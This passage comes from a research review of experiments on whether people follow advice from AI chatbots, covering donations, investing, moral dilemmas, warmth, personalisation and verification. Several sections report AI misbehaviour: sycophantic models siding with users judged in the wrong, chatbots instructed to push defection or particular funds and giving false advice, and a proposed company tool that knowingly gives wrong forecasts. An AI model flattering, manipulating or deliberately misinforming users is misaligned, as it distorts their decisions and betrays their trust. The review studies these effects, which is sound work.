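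The tie between model and human is mostly of historical interest because models have improved so much, but the difference between the two kinds of advice may be more lasting. People followed advice that gave them an excuse to do what earned them money, but not advice that would have cost them money. This was one of Maier and colleagues' concerns about sycophantic models, which could easily give people reasons to keep the prize. In their study, the group that talked to the model donated the least on average, but the difference is too uncertain to confirm the concern.

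Advice can also make people more generous. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, gave people advice before three economic games:

- **Stag hunt.** Two players each choose between a safe 50 tokens and a gamble that pays 100 if both choose it and nothing otherwise.
- **Public goods.** Two players each decide how much of 100 tokens to put into a shared fund, which grows by half before they split it equally. Each token a player puts in returns only 0.75 to that player, but also gives the other player 0.75.
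- **Dictator.** One player divides 100 tokens with another, who has no say.

Advice made people 14% more likely to choose the gamble in the stag hunt, and raised contributions by 19% in the public goods game and gifts by 8% in the dictator game. Advice from language models and advice from people both increased cooperation and generosity, but human advice had a larger effect, and players were more willing to pay for it.

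The wording of the advice may explain this better than its source. The appendix to an earlier draft, *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), reproduces the chatbots' advice, and much of it makes no recommendation. One passage on the stag hunt says that the safe option may suit cautious players, that the gamble may be reasonable for bold ones, and that no strategy is definitively correct, which leaves players with no clear advice to follow. The human advice came from earlier players, and Babin and Chauhan found that it was more specific. A chatbot that recommended the gamble might have done just as well.

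The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, in some versions of the experiment, players chose their source of advice, so those who picked human advice may have been more cooperative to begin with. Another version avoided this problem by assigning the source at random. Second, the stakes were small. A token was worth one US cent, so the most a player could earn in the stag hunt was a dollar.

### Helping someone decide, or pursuing an outcome

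The two donation experiments with live chats gave very different results, and sampling error can't explain the difference. Talking to ChatGPT changed the share of the money on offer that people donated by between −11 and +1 percentage points, while talking to Claude raised it by between 17 and 26 points.

One likely reason is that the models had different tasks. ChatGPT was helping someone decide, and it mostly took the user's plan as its starting point. Claude was pursuing an outcome, a larger donation, whatever the user had planned. In the terms used earlier in this report, ChatGPT gave advice and Claude engaged in persuasion. But the experiments also differ in other ways:

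| | Maier and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's task | Discuss the decision | Raise donations |
| Model | ChatGPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Money | £97 lottery prize | £1 bonus |
| Named an amount before the chat | Yes | No |
| Knew what they were talking to | Yes | No |
| Human comparison | Other participants | Professional canvassers |
| Baseline | No conversation | Chat about a neutral topic |

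The amount of money may matter a great deal, since people might give up 50 pence much more readily than £50. But it is unclear which experiment had the higher stakes. If there was only one prize for all 423 decision-makers, each decision was worth 23 pence on average, less than the guaranteed £1 that Hackenburg and colleagues offered.

Other experiments suggest that a model with an assigned goal can change paid choices. In *AI Advice and Cooperation*, Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) let 400 people consult GPT-4o before playing a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers had told the model to promote either cooperation or defection. Players who knew about this instruction still shifted toward the choice the model promoted, while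 only the model promoting defection clearly affected the choices of players who didn't know.

One player's chatbot gave the false advice that cooperating would maximise their earnings. But players who knew about the instruction weren't necessarily fooled by such advice, because they also knew that the other player's chatbot had the same bias. Someone willing to cooperate with a cooperator could reasonably expect more cooperation from a person whose chatbot recommended it. Players who knew about the instruction did expect more cooperation from the other player.

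*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) also found that people in a paid investment task moved towards whichever fund the researchers had told a chatbot to promote.

These effects may be smaller outside experiments. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. This is a good reason to doubt that a charity could triple its income by replacing its canvassers with a chatbot, because few passers-by would spend ten minutes typing to it. But a chatbot with a goal of its own would not face this obstacle when giving advice, because someone who asks it what to do is already paying attention.

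None of these experiments tested the same model with and without a goal on the same decision. Researchers could do this by repeating the £97 experiment with two extra groups, telling ChatGPT to raise donations in one and lower them in the other. Groups of around 140, like those Maier and colleagues used, should be large enough to detect an effect above roughly £8. An effect as large as the one on donations to Save the Children would be about £20 here.

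Another useful experiment would test a model that has no assigned goal but states its own view and keeps to it. ChatGPT-5.5 gave everything to charity when it decided alone, and people trusted it much more than they trusted each other. Participants might have given more if it had recommended donating the whole prize and explained why, or they might have trusted it less.

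## Do people give less weight to a model's advice than to a person's?

In the £97 donation experiment by Cheung, Maier and their colleagues, people rated a model as more trustworthy than a human adviser. Older research on machines gave reasons to expect the opposite. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants forecast how well business students would do and choose whether their pay would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had seen the statistical model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were more accurate than people's. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

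Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore found the reverse and called it algorithm appreciation. Using the judge-advisor system, they found that participants gave a numerical estimate more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) treats aversion and appreciation as the two main competing findings in this field. But the 2015 experiments measured which source people chose to rely on, while the 2019 experiments measured how far people moved towards advice they had already received.

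### A chatbot or an "expert"

Zhang ran an early test with a language model in April 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT appeared. The 118 participants, all students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects. For each question, a student divided 100% confidence among four answers, saw which answer the adviser recommended, and could then revise the split. All the advice came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, but Zhang told some students, chosen at random, that it came from an "AI chatbot" and the rest that it came from an "expert". Students earned points towards cash prizes for accurate and well-judged confidence.

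The weight of advice here is the increase in a student's confidence in the recommended answer, divided by the most it could have increased. A student who goes from 40% to 60% confidence has risen 20 of a possible 60 points, a weight of 0.33. The average was also about 0.33 among students who thought the advice came from a chatbot and saw no explanation.

Zhang had predicted that students would give the chatbot more weight than the expert. The estimated difference was in that direction but was only 0.03. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.14, which is wide compared with the average weight of 0.33. The experiment makes a very large effect of the label unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one in either direction.

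The students knew who was supposedly advising them, because they had to pass a check on it before they could start. Other null results are harder to interpret, because participants may not have noticed the label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on nutrition advice barely changed what readers thought of the advice. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it mentioned a source at all.

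Zhang's students also learned the right answer after each question, so they could have turned against the chatbot after seeing it err, as people did with the statistical model in 2015. The evidence that they did is mixed. When a student's experience suggested that the adviser was 10 percentage points more accurate, the weight given to its advice rose by 6.0 points if it was labeled a chatbot and 5.1 points if it was labeled an expert, a difference well within the margin of error. But the effect of whether the latest piece of advice had been right did differ between the two labels, so a mild version of the 2015 finding remains possible.

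The students clearly used too little of the advice, whoever they thought had given it. Zhang calculates that they underweighted it by more than half and would have scored better by trusting it more. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports a similar bias in two experiments in which 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers of varying quality.

### Investors who would rather ask a person

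Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, measured people's preference for human or AI advice and the weight the same people gave to the advice they received. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, reports on their three experiments, with more than 1,250 participants in total. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most preferred a person. Then, in a judge-advisor system, they invested real money with advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser.

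In all three experiments, people moved about as far towards the AI's advice as towards the person's. One of the experiments also measured trust. Participants who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they did not give the AI's advice less weight when they got it.

The preference for a person may have been weaker than this suggests. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports figures for two experiments with 138 and 578 people, probably the first two of the three. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). In the smaller experiment, the average rating was 56.8, a slight preference for a human. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no detectable difference between human and AI advisers. The larger experiment replicated these results.

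People with strong preferences did give more weight to the kind of adviser they favoured. In a later abstract covering the same number of participants, Musso (2024) concludes that preference and use of advice are independent. That goes too far if strong preferences change how people use advice. A more careful conclusion is that a mild preference for human advisers barely predicts how much weight someone will give to a model's advice. What people said they would do with the advice predicted their use of it better than their preference for an adviser did. Stated intention was also the best predictor of following advice in the UK AI Security Institute's trial.

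*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found in three paid experiments with 1,176 people that participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. But when they could pick their own adviser, most picked the professional. ChatGPT's advantage shrank when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, perhaps because lucky or unlucky results distracted them from the quality of the recommendation.

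In the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, human advisers with a financial incentive also influenced investors significantly less than a chatbot did. This is good evidence that people will act on a model's advice at least as readily as on a person's. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to the label "AI" itself, because the chatbot may have made better arguments.

At least one investment experiment found some aversion to AI advice. In a dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts tested 384 people with the judge-advisor system. They favoured advice labelled as human over advice labelled as AI, but only when the advice was to invest less. Because the effect appeared for only one direction of advice, it needs replicating before it can count as strong evidence.

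### Which person?

Most of these experiments compared the model with a stranger, and the result can change when people know the adviser. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* reports that people preferred financial advice from a romantic partner to advice from an AI alone. They were just as likely to follow the partner's advice when the partner had used an AI. A partner knows the person they are advising and often shares the money, so preferring the partner's advice needn't involve prejudice against machines.

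*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment in which one of Germany's largest savings banks offered customers investment advice from an AI, either alone or with a banker as gatekeeper. According to HEC Paris, whose researchers took part, customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved because they felt more comfortable with the decision.

People may follow a human adviser who uses AI more closely than an AI alone because they discount machines, or because they like having two sources agree. A Canadian experiment in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) helps to separate these explanations because it included a group advised only by a human. Participants followed a human adviser who used an AI tool most closely. Their allocations deviated from the suggestion 9% less than those of people advised by a human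 alone, and 6% less than those of people advised by an AI alone. People therefore followed the human alone no more closely than the AI alone, and found the combination more convincing than either.

### Two AI advisers at once

An employee may see a recommendation from the company's software and then ask a chatbot for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) studied this situation in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, using a mathematical model and an online game. The game's 69 players made forecasts for a city manager, received numerical advice and then gave a final forecast. In some rounds, the advice came from both a company AI and a personal AI.

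In the mathematical model, people average their own first estimate with the advice according to how precise they believe each to be:

$$\text{final} = \frac{\text{first} + a \times \text{company AI} + b \times \text{personal AI}}{1 + a + b}$$

Here *a* and *b* are how precise the person thinks each source is, relative to their own estimate. If they think all three are equally precise, *a* and *b* both equal 1, and each estimate gets a third of the weight. In the game, players did keep roughly one-third of the weight on their first forecast, and divided the rest between the two AI sources.

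The two AI sources together received about two-thirds of the weight, far more than the 0.33 and 0.43 that Zhang and Musso found for a single adviser. The tasks were different, and 69 people is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if people average in each new adviser's opinion. Someone who is too sceptical of one model could still give AI most of the weight in a decision after consulting two. If both products run on similar models, they will often make the same mistakes, so the second opinion will be worth less than the weight it receives.

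Liu and Sinchaisri focus on how the company should respond to this. If it can predict what the personal AI will recommend, it can shift its own advice the other way. Suppose the correct forecast is 120, the personal AI will recommend 150, and an employee's first estimate is 126. If the employee weights all three numbers equally, honest company advice of 120 leads to a final forecast of 132. If the company tool recommends 90 instead, the final forecast is 122, much closer to the correct 120. But an employee who never consults the personal AI averages 126 with 90 and gets 108, whereas honest advice would have led to 123.

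The researchers tried a simple version of this policy in the game, and it reduced the average error without eliminating it. It was designed for players who would give no weight to their own first forecasts, but the players gave those forecasts about a third of the weight. The policy also requires a company to give its staff numbers it knows are wrong, and staff who found out might reasonably stop listening.

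### What people say about advice on health and ethics

Most studies of more personal subjects measure people's opinions of advice, not what they do with it. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg had 1,502 American adults read fictional conversations where someone asked for health advice, such as whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol or seek emergency care for chest discomfort. The advice was the same whether it was attributed to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The researchers also varied whether the advice was intuitive or counterintuitive but medically accurate.

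On a five-point scale, readers rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. They also said they would be more willing to follow the human nurse. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12. That gap of 0.34 is about the same size as the human nurse's lead over ChatGPT (0.32) and the AI nurse (0.40), although Dolan's headline says that intuitiveness matters most.

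Readers discounted counterintuitive advice more in the chest-discomfort case, where rejecting sound advice could do the most harm. They also discounted such advice when it came from the human nurse. If a chatbot mostly gives advice that people find surprising, they may discount it for that reason, and researchers who did not vary the content could mistake this for algorithm aversion.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports on research by Terwiesch, Nave and Meincke. Most people would not prefer to take ethical advice from a computer, but they felt more positively about it once they had seen how good it could be. This change in attitude does not show whether they would act differently in a dilemma of their own.

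People may also object to a machine telling them what to do, however good its advice is. A blog post, *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, summarises Wiesenfeld and Nov's study of health and financial advice. Participants wanted a human expert to lay out the options and recommend one, but wanted an AI only to lay out the options.

### Choosing an adviser and using advice

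Musso distinguishes between preferring an adviser and using advice. People have to compare advisers to say which one they prefer, but when they use advice, they usually have a single recommendation and need only decide whether it improves on their own judgement. A simple calculation shows how much this distinction can matter.

Suppose a woman believes that a human adviser's errors have the same variance as her own, and that a model's errors have a somewhat higher variance. If she can choose between them, she will always pick the human. The table shows the best weight to give each adviser's recommendation if her beliefs are correct, using the formula from the first section.

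| Model's error variance, in her view (human's = 1) | Adviser she chooses | Weight on human's advice | Weight on model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Human | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | Human | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Human | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If everyone held the beliefs in the top row, a survey would find that they all preferred human advisers, while a judge-advisor experiment would probably find no difference in the weight they gave to human and model advice. But people who strongly believe the model is worse should give its advice less weight, which fits Musso's finding about people with strong preferences.

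The arithmetic can't explain why people in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* mostly chose the professional but followed ChatGPT more. That pattern requires their opinion of ChatGPT to improve when they see its advice, because they can then judge the recommendation and not just the label. The Wharton result supports this idea. Zhang's experiment offers less support, because the label mattered no more to students who saw only an answer than to those who also got an explanation to judge, although the estimates are imprecise.

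People also choose advisers for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes research in which participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent. But they could be reluctant to tell a human adviser about embarrassing mistakes such as frivolous spending, because a knowledgeable person might judge them. According to Antipov, Musso and Kappes think people may also dislike AI for reasons that hardly affect how they assess a particular recommendation.

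The most serious evidence against the idea that people discount models only when choosing an adviser comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports that people showed no significant preference when they only evaluated advice, but favoured humans when they had to decide whether to accept a recommendation. Part of the conflict may come from how the pooled studies measured acceptance, since saying that one would accept a recommendation is different from moving money because of it. The pattern also isn't universal, since Landrum's readers were only evaluating advice and still favoured the human nurse.

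The same meta-analysis found that the preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance, which is a good reason for caution about the experiments that found equal weights. Zhang's students competed for prizes of $10 and $50, and Musso's participants played an investment game. These experiments can't rule out that people would discount a model's advice more heavily when deciding whether to have surgery.

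Experiments that give everyone the advice also don't measure whether people would seek it out, as they must outside the laboratory. When players in the game by Liu and Sinchaisri had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's recommendation, some went without it. People who get the advice must still decide whether to use it. In *Do humans trust advice more if it comes from ai?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and Gerstenberg (2022) separate that decision from the decision about how far to change an answer, and find that people who accept an AI's advice treat it much like advice from their peers.

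Attitudes probably have more influence at this stage, when people decide whether to ask AI for advice. In the Pew survey, adults who were mainly excited about AI were almost three times as likely to use chatbots for health as those who were mainly concerned. But attitudes and use don't always match. Kappes points out that young people use AI more than older people do, yet view it more negatively. And an employee whose software displays a recommendation on every case doesn't decide whether to ask for one. She is more like Musso's investors, whose distrust of AI did not reduce its influence on them.

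## What makes people more likely to follow the advice?

Telling people that advice comes from a model usually has little effect on how closely they follow it, so researchers have looked for causes in the advice itself. They have varied how much the model knows about the user, how friendly it sounds, whether it takes the user's side and whether it gives reasons. Researchers can assign these features at random, but they can't do the same with a user's trust in chatbots or knowledge of a subject, so findings about those traits are only correlations.

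### Knowing about the user

In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, personalisation raised the share of people who reported following the advice by about four percentage points. In a longer experiment at Google DeepMind, it appeared to have the opposite effect, at least at first.

As they report in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries. Beforehand, everyone filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, lifestyle and life events. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups:

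- **Memory.** The chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations.
- **Survey.** The chatbot received a profile based on the questionnaire.
- **Control.** The chatbot received no personal information.

After every conversation, participants rated how readily they would accept and act on the chatbot's suggestions, which the researchers call advice uptake. These ratings record only what participants said they would do, since nobody checked what they went on to do. After the last conversation, they also had to think of unusual uses for a household object. An AI suggested uses, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones.

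The table shows how far each personalised group differed from the control group, in standard deviations. For the daily ratings, the standard deviation leaves out stable differences between people, so the effects look larger than they would in ordinary standard deviations.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Advice uptake, first day | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Closeness to the chatbot, first day | −0.07 | 0.15 |
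| Impossible suggestions accepted, last day | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted, last day | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Comfort asking chatbots for advice, after the study | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Only three results were statistically significant: the two differences in advice uptake and the memory group's acceptance of plausible suggestions. The researchers did not correct them for the number of outcomes tested, and the result on plausible suggestions (p = 0.027) could easily be due to chance.

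General instructions on how to personalise may have made the chatbot's advice less appealing, a possibility Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge. On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on, only these instructions, which the control group's chatbot lacked. Yet uptake was nearly as low in the memory group as in the survey group. The researchers also suggest that people may have resisted advice from a chatbot that seemed to know them too soon, but the memory group's result means this can't be the whole explanation.

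Uptake then rose in every group. It rose faster in the survey group than in the control group, and by the fifth day the gap had shrunk by about half. The control group's rise was almost as large as the gap on the first day, which suggests that getting used to a chatbot may matter as much as personalisation. But everyone had five conversations, so the number of conversations was not randomised, and the changing topics may also have contributed to the rise.

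The British and DeepMind results may differ because they measured different things. The British participants reported two to three weeks later what they had done, whereas the DeepMind participants said a few minutes after the conversation what they were inclined to do. Someone could find a personalised chatbot presumptuous and still find its advice easier to carry out because it suits their life. Personalisation may also make little difference either way, since the British effect was only just distinguishable from zero. Participants in the DeepMind study clearly noticed the personalisation, so a failure to personalise doesn't explain the small effects on most outcomes.

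### Sounding friendly

Liao and Sundar tested in *Chat but Verify* whether a conversational manner makes false information more believable. They asked 477 people to try what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information in reply. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

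The researchers randomly assigned participants to either a more conversational or a less conversational version of the assistant. Those who used the more conversational one found the false information more credible. Liao and Sundar think this is because a conversational manner weakens people's assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

They also randomly varied whether participants could check the answer. Some had no way to check it, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that led to a verification website. Some of them had to click it, and the rest could choose. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so the warning icon alone did not lower it.

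When clicking was optional, people who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to click, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The group that had to click provides better evidence, because everyone in it checked. Even so, the experiment measured how far people believed the assistant, and no participant had to make a decision about treatment.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured the choices of 199 participants who answered six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Participants earned 10 pence for each correct answer. Each question appeared next to a chatbot's answer, and three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions or look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

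About half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers with emojis and emotional language, beginning with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm one more often than with the neutral one, even though they could have checked the answers.

This is stronger evidence than a credibility rating, although the chatbot was supplying facts and the sums of money were tiny. The experiment may also understate the effect of warmth, because even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm. Participants rated its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm chatbot.

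The length and speed of a reply may matter more than its tone. In the experiments on policy opinions, models lost their advantage over coached debaters when researchers made the models' replies shorter and slower.

### Taking the user's side

A model can influence what people do by agreeing with them, even if it suggests nothing new. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in three experiments on conflicts between people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that sided either with the poster or with the forum.

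In the third experiment, people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the same paper).

Participants answered on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower they scored when the reply took their side than when it criticised them.

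| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair meant participants' agreement that they should apologise, do something to improve the situation or change something about themselves. The effect on this willingness was less than half as large in the live chats as in either reading experiment, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own conflicts. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Among those who received the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the supportive one. Writing an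 apology is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but participants did not have to send one.

The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may partly explain the effect, because people who hear nothing about the other side have less reason to apologise. The researchers didn't vary this separately, so the explanation is untested.

One of the reading experiments also varied the tone of the reply, and a warm, human-like tone made no detectable difference to whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the conflict. This doesn't necessarily contradict the effect of warmth that Yazan and colleagues found. Their participants were answering obscure questions and may have had little besides the chatbot's manner to judge it by, whereas people reading about a family argument can judge the content of the reply for themselves.

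A University of Michigan study found that people discounted a model that disagreed with them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more willing to make amends after a model criticised them than after it took their side. These findings don't necessarily conflict. The experiments had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval, so they don't show whether criticism made participants more willing to make amends or support made them less willing.

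Suppose that, without advice, people would rate their willingness to repair a conflict at 5.0. The two groups would end up 0.5 apart if support lowered this to 4.5 and criticism had no effect, or if criticism raised it to 5.5 and support had no effect. The difference of 0.49 in the live chats fits either case, or something in between. If people discount disagreement, as in the Michigan study, more of the difference probably comes from support.

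The two findings are also consistent on how people view the model. Participants in the live chats trusted the critical model less and were less inclined to use it again. Someone may therefore change their mind about one conflict after a model disagrees with them, but not ask it about the next.

Outside experiments, users are unlikely to encounter a model instructed to condemn them. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. These tests date from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

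A sycophantic model that endorses what someone already intends to do makes them more confident and, in this case, less willing to apologise. The weight of advice doesn't capture the added confidence. It would be misleading to describe all this as following advice, because the model gives the person nothing new to follow.

### Giving reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examined whether people follow a model's advice because its reasons convince them or simply because it has made a recommendation. Participants considered everyday dilemmas, and their answers had no real consequences. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then discovers that they could get $300 for it online. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the unselfish option),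 and could change their answer after reading the advice.

In an experiment with 663 people, the model always recommended the selfish option. The researchers randomly varied how it justified this:

- **Good reasons.** The model argued, for example, that the extra $100 would be useful and that the uncle would probably understand.
- **No reasons.** It made the recommendation and then merely restated the dilemma at similar length.
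- **Bad reasons.** It claimed, among other things, that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

Advice given without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while advice backed by absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and urge caution about it.

Landes and colleagues' experiment shows that a bare recommendation is enough to shift people's answers, but it leaves unclear whether good reasons add to the effect. They conclude that good reasons were no more persuasive than none. However, the reported averages imply that people given good reasons shifted their answers by about 10 points, 3 more than those given none, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 7 for the difference. Good reasons might therefore have added nothing, or they might have doubled the effect of the advice.

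Most participants initially leaned towards the unselfish option, so the model's advice went against their view. Those given good reasons or no reasons moved from 25 to 17 on average. If the advice counts as recommending −50, they moved about 11% of the way towards it. This weight of advice, 0.11, is well below the 0.33 and 0.43 in the quiz and investment experiments. People may give less weight to advice on moral questions, or to advice that contradicts a firm opinion.

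Advice with bad reasons pushed people in the opposite direction from the other two kinds of advice, but participants' own accounts did not reflect this difference. All three groups agreed to about the same extent that they would have given the same answer whatever the model advised.

#### Does a bad record matter?

In an earlier experiment with 490 people, Landes and colleagues varied the quality of the model's previous advice. Participants first asked the model two questions of their own. It gave some participants useful answers and others nonsense, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance sessions to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. It then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma like the one about the laptop.

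People said they would be much less willing to follow the model that had given absurd answers earlier, but its bad record did not detectably reduce its influence on their own answers. The researchers estimated that advice to choose the selfish option moved people by about 18 points whether the model's earlier answers had been useful or absurd. Given the statistical uncertainty, any reduction in influence was probably no more than about a fifth.

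This seems at odds with Zhang's quiz experiment, in which students gave more weight to advice from an adviser who had been accurate so far. But the students learned the correct answer after every question, and if they didn't know a subject, they had little else to judge a recommendation by. A person with an opinion about the uncle and the laptop can assess the advice directly.

Landes and colleagues propose that people check whether each piece of advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. Their results fit another explanation equally well, which is that people may need either good reasons or a good record. The model with a bad record gave good reasons on the dilemma, and the model that gave no reasons had a good record. Testing a model with a bad record that gives no reasons would distinguish the explanations. People should still follow its advice if they defer to anything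 that looks acceptable, but not if they need good reasons or a good record.

In the dilemmas, advice to choose the selfish option changed answers more than advice to choose the unselfish one. Similarly, in the die-rolling experiment, first reported in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), advice to lie changed what people reported, but advice to be honest did not. In the dilemmas, though, the selfish advice could also move answers further, because most people started closer to the unselfish end of the scale.

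### Who follows the advice

The students in Zhang's study relied more on the advice in unfamiliar subjects, which makes sense if they knew their own answers there were less accurate. But their knowledge wasn't randomly assigned, and students who know a lot of history may also differ in confidence or in how they use chatbots. An experiment could test whether unfamiliarity itself increases reliance by teaching a random half of the participants about a subject before they receive advice on it.

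Experience with chatbots is harder to interpret because it seems to make people more likely to follow advice in some cases and less likely in others. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, experienced users were more likely to report following the advice, and students in Zhang's study gave the advice more weight if they had used ChatGPT before. But in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots and AI gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong.

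These results are compatible if using chatbots and understanding them have different effects. People who used chatbots more often scored higher on knowledge of them (a correlation of 0.41) and trusted them more (0.33). A frequent user may therefore be both more willing to accept an answer and better at recognising when it needs checking. A study that measures only how often people use chatbots cannot separate these two tendencies.

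Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended more on their general attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answers themselves. Some people checked every answer, in some cases because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Others never saw a need to check. Neither group based the decision on the particular answer, so making it easier to check won't necessarily lead people to check the answers that are wrong.

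A weakness of the trust result is that Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something participants already had before the study, but measured it after the six questions. Checking an answer and finding it wrong might have lowered participants' trust, rather than low trust leading them to check.

Cheng and colleagues looked for people who were immune to sycophancy and found no obvious group. Sycophantic advice still affected how much people felt they were in the right, and how willing they were to repair a conflict, after accounting for age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI. The effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. But this is also a correlation, and people may call an adviser objective because it agreed with them.

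### Which findings have been replicated

Evidence from separate teams supports the result on reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice changed people's judgements about equally with or without an argument. In Zhang's experiment, written explanations also did not significantly change how much weight students gave to advice overall. Only one experiment has shown the reversal after absurd reasons.

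The "AI" label also had a weak effect in studies of moral and personal advice. Landes and colleagues attributed the same advice to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD, and Cheng and colleagues attributed the same replies to either an AI or a person. In both studies, people trusted the human more but were influenced about equally by either source.

Cheng and colleagues found effects of sycophancy in all three of their experiments, but the same team ran them all. The three-week study in which sycophantic chatbots made dealing with other people feel more effortful isn't fully independent support, because Cheng and Lee worked on it too. An independent team could repeat the live chats and add a group that describes its conflict but receives no reply. That would show how much of the difference comes from support and how much from criticism.

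Studies of friendliness by Liao and Sundar and by Yazan and colleagues found effects in the same direction, but on different outcomes, so neither replicates the other. The two large experiments on personalisation found effects in opposite directions.

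## Can people tell good advice from bad, and do they decide better with it?

A chatbot can influence people by being friendly, agreeing with them or simply making a recommendation, whether or not its advice is correct. The advice improves their decisions only if it is usually right or they can tell when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this with film trivia, medical scenarios and well-known errors of judgement, where they can mark each decision as right or wrong.

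### Film questions that the model gets wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that few people have written about online, so a model trained on text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

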